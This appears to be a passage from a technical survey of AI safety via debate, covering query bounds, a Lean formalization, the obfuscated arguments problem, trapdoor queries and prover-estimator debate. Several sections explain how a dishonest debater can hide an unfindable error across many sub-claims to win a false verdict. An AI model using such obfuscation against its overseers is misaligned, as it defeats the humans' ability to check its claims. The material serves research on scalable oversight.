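For the rule in the last row, Theorem 6.2 allows about T² queries, while a judge without debaters could run M with T queries. A statistical test designed for nearly unanimous answers would need fewer than T², but still about T. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that the theorem saves queries only when K grows more slowly than √T, and they consider a constant K the most interesting case. Even with K = 1, the constants in the printed rules are so large that the judge collects about 20 million answers for a challenge. These constants were not chosen for practical use, but the judge in Theorem 5.3 needs only one query, largely because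 the oracle there is deterministic.

The *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* proves in Lean that the protocol of Theorem 6.2 reaches the right verdict with the required probability. It counts only oracle queries towards running time, and its slightly different Lipschitz condition makes the theorem a little stronger. Its constants also differ from the printed ones, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust the formal version.

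In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) announced the Lean formalization as a fun exercise on a fairly simple theorem. The proofs of Theorems 5.1, 5.3 and 7.1 are simpler still, but the Lean code doesn't include them. These theorems don't follow from the result proved in Lean either, because for the rule "all T answers are yes" that result would give a bound of about T² queries instead of one.

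## Computations too long to write out in steps a human can judge

Every theorem so far starts from a machine M whose steps are either simple calculations or questions that a person can answer. The honest debater must run M, and in the transcript protocol A writes out the whole run. The theorems therefore help only with tasks that have a transcript of manageable length in which a person could judge every step.

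The 2023 protocols can be hard to satisfy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a model that makes a large change to a piece of software. The model has to document how and why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any objection B might raise.

### The defence from the extended Church-Turing thesis

The post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* uses the *extended Church-Turing thesis* to address the concern that some computations can't be broken down into steps people can judge. The thesis holds that a Turing machine can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement and an AI system's reasoning are both computations, so the version a person can follow should be at most polynomially longer than the version the AI uses.

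The post then acknowledges that a polynomial slowdown can still be impractical. If the AI needs n steps and the human-judgeable version needs n¹⁰⁰, a ten-step computation becomes 10¹⁰⁰ steps. Even a quadratic slowdown can be too large. A model might have learned a shortcut from its training data that takes a million steps, while a justification that people could follow takes a million million. No developer could have A write out the long version for every practice question.

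The defence also has a gap, because simulating a computation is different from justifying its result. A person could check every multiplication inside a neural network, using a record about as long as the network's own computation. This would confirm that the network outputs "yes" without establishing that "yes" is the right answer.

### Two oracles

To study this problem, the post adds a second oracle, D, which represents what a trained debater can answer immediately. The human oracle, which the theorems call O, is here called H. Both oracles can return yes, no or ⊥, which means "I don't know". D can answer every question that H can, and some that H cannot.

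The post assumes that people could follow D's answers if someone spelled them out. Formally, it assumes that a program that queries only H can reproduce D's answer to a question z in O(c(|z|)) steps, where |z| is the length of the question and c is a cost function. For example, D might recognise at once that a function in a program is correct, and the spelled-out answer would be a line-by-line explanation.

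Suppose M runs for 1,000 steps, each of them a query to D, and each query expands into 1,000 steps that a person can judge. The full human-judgeable transcript has 1,000,000 steps. A recursive debate would try to write out only a small part of it:

1. A writes the 1,000 steps of M with D's answers.
2. B names a step that is wrong.
3. A writes the 1,000-step expansion of the query at that step.
4. B names a wrong step in the expansion.
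5. The judge checks that step, with at most one question to a person.

A writes about 2,000 steps instead of 1,000,000. With a third level of expansion, A would write about 3,000 instead of a billion.

### An error that neither debater can find

The saving depends on B knowing which of A's answers is wrong. Suppose D returns "I don't know" for all 1,000 queries, and A′ writes definite answers anyway. Of these, 999 are right and one is wrong, and A′ does not know which. B may know that the final result is false, and therefore that some answer is wrong, but may have to expand all 1,000 queries to find it, which takes 1,000,000 steps. If B names an answer at random, it picks a correct one 999 times out of 1,000, and A′ then wins.

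For this example to work, the post's definitions need a small change: the expansion has to give the true answer even when D answers "I don't know". As written, the expansion always reproduces D's answer, so expanding an "I don't know" would give "I don't know" and expose A′ for having written anything else.

Barnes and Christiano described this *obfuscated arguments problem* in *Debate update* in 2020, after testing debate with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, and Barnes and Christiano did not have a fix.

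In the standard example, x is the product of two large secret primes, and A′ claims that x is prime. Both debaters can run a fast primality test, which shows that x is composite without revealing a factor. A′ divides the numbers from 2 to √x into intervals and claims, for each interval, that it contains no factor of x. Exactly one of these claims is false.

If x is small, B can find the false claim. For example, if x is 8,633 and the intervals are 2–10, 11–20 and so on up to 91–92, B tries the candidates, finds that 8,633 = 89 × 97, and challenges the interval 81–90. But if x has 2,048 bits, B cannot factor it and can only guess an interval. A′ divides that interval into smaller ones, and B guesses again. With 1,000 intervals per round, they reach a single number after about 103 rounds. The judge divides x by that number, almost certainly finds that it is not a factor, and rules for A′.

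This example works only while factoring is hard. Guan and colleagues mention results discovered by AI, still under review in October 2026, that would lead to a faster algorithm for the problem behind elliptic-curve cryptography. If factoring became easy, A′ would need a different problem where both sides can tell that an error exists but cannot find it.

Letting B win by saying "there is an error here somewhere" would not help, because B′ could say the same about any long, correct argument.

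### Recursion that the honest debater can follow

The halving protocol is also recursive, and its claims have the same structure as the intervals, in that a claim about a stretch of the computation is true if the claims about both halves are true. It avoids the problem because B can always recompute the disputed half instead of guessing.

This protection disappears if M takes too many steps for B to run. In a dispute about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, A′ could make up a middle configuration, and a B with limited computing power might not know which half to challenge. The halving protocol would then have an obfuscated arguments problem too. So recursion is safe exactly when the honest debater can work out the answer to every sub-claim the dishonest debater can lead it to.

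It is less clear how often such arguments come up outside cryptography. A commenter on the post suggested that they may be possible only in special circumstances, because A′ must spread the chance of an error over many sub-claims without contradicting itself. The commenter also gave a worrying everyday example, the claim "I learnt this from many relevant examples in the training data".

The reply was that weak versions are probably common. When a user asks for the best plan, A may offer the best one it has found, knowing that more work would probably find a better one. B can often win such a debate if it gets more computing time than A. A developer could run the debate twice, giving the extra time to A in one run and to B in the other, and see whether the verdict changes. Factoring is harder to handle because a little extra time doesn't bring B closer to a factor.

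### Planted questions

One proposed repair lets B test whether A can answer the kind of question its argument depends on. In the factoring case, B chooses two primes and multiplies them to get a new number y. It then asks a fresh copy of A, which has not seen the debate, whether a certain interval contains a factor of y. B knows the answer because it chose the primes. If the copy answers incorrectly, B may continue the debate on that question and win. Otherwise, B has to challenge one of A's original answers.

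The post calls such a planted question a *trapdoor* query. B must be able to create the question together with its answer, and A must not be able to tell it apart from the real ones. If B chooses its primes in an unusual way, A′ may notice and truthfully say "I don't know" about y, while still claiming to know about x.

A commenter asked why the copy wouldn't say "I don't know" every time. The reply was that this would count against A only if the planted question were known to be about as hard as the original. The researchers did not know how to state such a condition usefully, so they could not make the protocol work.

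B also can't always create a suitable question. Let h be a cryptographic hash function that turns 2n bits into n bits. Suppose the task is to find, for a given x, a w such that h(x, w) is all zeros. To plant such a question, B needs an x and a matching w. Finding even one such pair is hard, and with n = 256 it would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

The difficulty disappears if the question gives both x and y and asks for a w with h(x, w) = y. B can then pick x and w at random and compute y. The resulting question, which leaves out w, looks like any other. This works because B can choose the target to fit the solution, whereas in the first task the target is fixed.

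The post tries to extend this trick to other problems by letting B reverse the check. B would pick a question and a candidate solution, and if the candidate failed the check, B would ask for something that fails it instead. This would produce realistic questions only if the reversed problems were about as common as the originals. But reversing a check can make an easy problem intractable. A computer can quickly tell whether two towns are connected by a route of at most 10 kilometres. Telling whether they are connected by a route *longer* than a given length, with no place visited twice, is NP-hard, so debaters with limited computing power cannot be expected to solve it in general.

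### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and Irving announced a different fix in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (June 2025). B estimates how likely each sub-claim is to be true, instead of having to find the false one, and A has to find a mistake in those estimates. If neither debater can locate the flaw, B wins.

In outline, the protocol works as follows:

1. A states its answer to the question, and B states the probability that the answer is yes. A receives a small reward if a random draw with B's probability matches A's answer.
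2. A says whether B's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the current claim into sub-claims.
3. B gives a probability for every combination of answers to the sub-claims. The protocol draws one combination at random and works out what it implies for the current claim. A gains if the result differs from B's earlier probability in the direction that A named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
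4. A picks one sub-claim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it.
5. At the bottom level, a person's answer replaces the random draw.

The game is again zero-sum. The stakes grow with each level, so that an honest A who catches B late in the debate can make up for earlier losses.

Suppose A′ claims that x is prime, divides the candidate factors into ten intervals, and claims of each interval that it contains no factor. One interval does contain a factor, but neither debater can do better than guess which. B gives each interval a 10% chance of containing it, so B rates each of the ten claims as 90% likely to be true. In every combination of truth values that B considers possible, one claim is false and x is therefore composite. B already believes that x is composite, so A′ gains nothing in step 3.

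A′ then has to pick an interval and bet that the 90% is either too low or too high. If it bets "too low", it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so its average gain is zero. Betting "too high" also averages zero.

The same estimates cause trouble for an honest A. Suppose x is prime and A argues for this with the ten intervals. B′ can again rate each claim as 90% likely and conclude that x is composite. B′ is wrong about x but only 0.1 off on any one interval, so A gains little by exposing that error. A needs an argument in which small mistakes about the sub-claims cannot add up to a large mistake about the main claim.

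### The stability condition and the guarantee

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a breakdown *ρ-stable* if, for every ε > 0, sub-answers that are each wrong with probability at most ε give a result that is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are correlated. ρ turns out to be the same measure that Li and colleagues use. It is 4 for a two-thirds majority, and q if all q sub-claims must be true. If only 50 of 99 studies support a conclusion, a single error can overturn it, and ρ is 50. In the software example, A would need enough tests that its case doesn't depend on any one of them.

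The 2025 preprint defined stability with conditional probabilities, which led to an error in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and joined as coauthors for the July 2026 revision. The corrected definition uses the overall probability that each sub-answer is wrong.

In the corrected Theorem 6.1, a claim has q sub-claims, the breakdown has d levels, and n is the length of the input. The theorem makes two promises:

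- Completeness: suppose that, on all but a fraction γ of inputs, A can answer every sub-claim correctly, and that on all but a fraction γ the breakdown is ρ-stable. Then an honest A has an expected payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of inputs, against any B′.
- Soundness: for every strategy of A′ and every η > 0, some strategy for B keeps the average payoff of A′ to at most P/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where P is the fraction of inputs on which A′ gives the right answer. B's strategy is a circuit of size O(q·2³ᑫ·n·d²/η²) that may call A′ at every gate.

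Soundness does not require stability. A may lose with a true claim if its only argument is unstable, but instability does not help A win with a false one.

Theorem 6.2 turns these promises into a statement about training. Suppose A commits to a strategy first and B responds to it, and suppose each of the two completeness conditions is violated on at most a fraction ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of inputs. Then in every approximate equilibrium, A answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε. With ρ = 4, d = 5 and ε = 1%, the allowed fraction for each condition is about one input in 400,000.

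The payoffs are also small. With the same ρ and d, the guaranteed payoff for an honest A is 1/4,096. If A′ is wrong on 10% of inputs, its payoff is at most 0.9/4,096 + η. The guarantee separates the two only if η is less than 1/40,960. The bound on B's circuit contains the factor 1/η², which is then over 1.6 billion.

In general, η must shrink like 1/ρᵈ, so the bound on B's work grows like ρ²ᵈ. Checking the full tree of sub-claims takes about qᵈ steps, so the bound can improve on a full check only if ρ² is less than q. For ρ = 4, this requires at least 17 sub-claims per claim, which makes the factor 2³ᑫ at least 2⁵¹, or about 2 × 10¹⁵. This factor doesn't grow with depth, but it makes the bound useless at any practical size. A trained B might need far less work than the bound.

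The proof shows that a fairly small B exists, but nobody can build B by following the proof, so training would have to find it. The proof starts B with equal probabilities for all combinations of answers and adjusts them whenever a simple test that uses A′ can tell them from the truth. After a limited number of adjustments, no such test can detect an error. But choosing each adjustment requires knowing the true answers, which in general takes exponential computing time.

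### A limit for black-box judgement

The protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 needs no such search, because B can calculate how often to challenge each sub-claim. If A′ gives a wrong answer, each debate catches it with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

Suppose a claim depends on whether a majority of 99 papers support it, and A′ says that two-thirds do. Suppose also that each paper's claim depends on another 99 sources in the same way, down to five levels. The full tree then ends in about 9.5 billion questions. With ρ = 4, each debate uses one human answer and catches A′ with probability at least 1/1,024, so about 4,700 debates catch A′ with probability 99%. Theorem 5.3 would need only one human answer in total, but the debaters would have to predict the answers to all 9.5 billion questions.

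Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. Suppose every claim in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the questions at the bottom are all different. Then a judge needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ queries to be right with probability at least 1 − ε, even if an honest B helps and the judge can see the whole tree. This count includes B's predictions of human answers, so it does not contradict Theorem 5.3, which uses a single question.

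When every part of an argument must hold, ρ equals q and the limit is about qᵈ, the size of the full tree. In the halving protocol, for example, each claim rests on two halves that must both be correct, so ρ = 2, and a run of T steps has log₂ T levels. The limit is then about 2^(log₂ T) = T, so an honest B has to do about as much work as running M, as it does in Theorem 5.1.

Li and colleagues suggest that a better protocol might use B's ability to solve the same problems as A, or some knowledge of how people judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters write mathematical arguments, where every step must hold, as proofs that a program such as Lean can check, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence. A contract fits neither category well, because every clause has to be sound and only people can judge whether it is.
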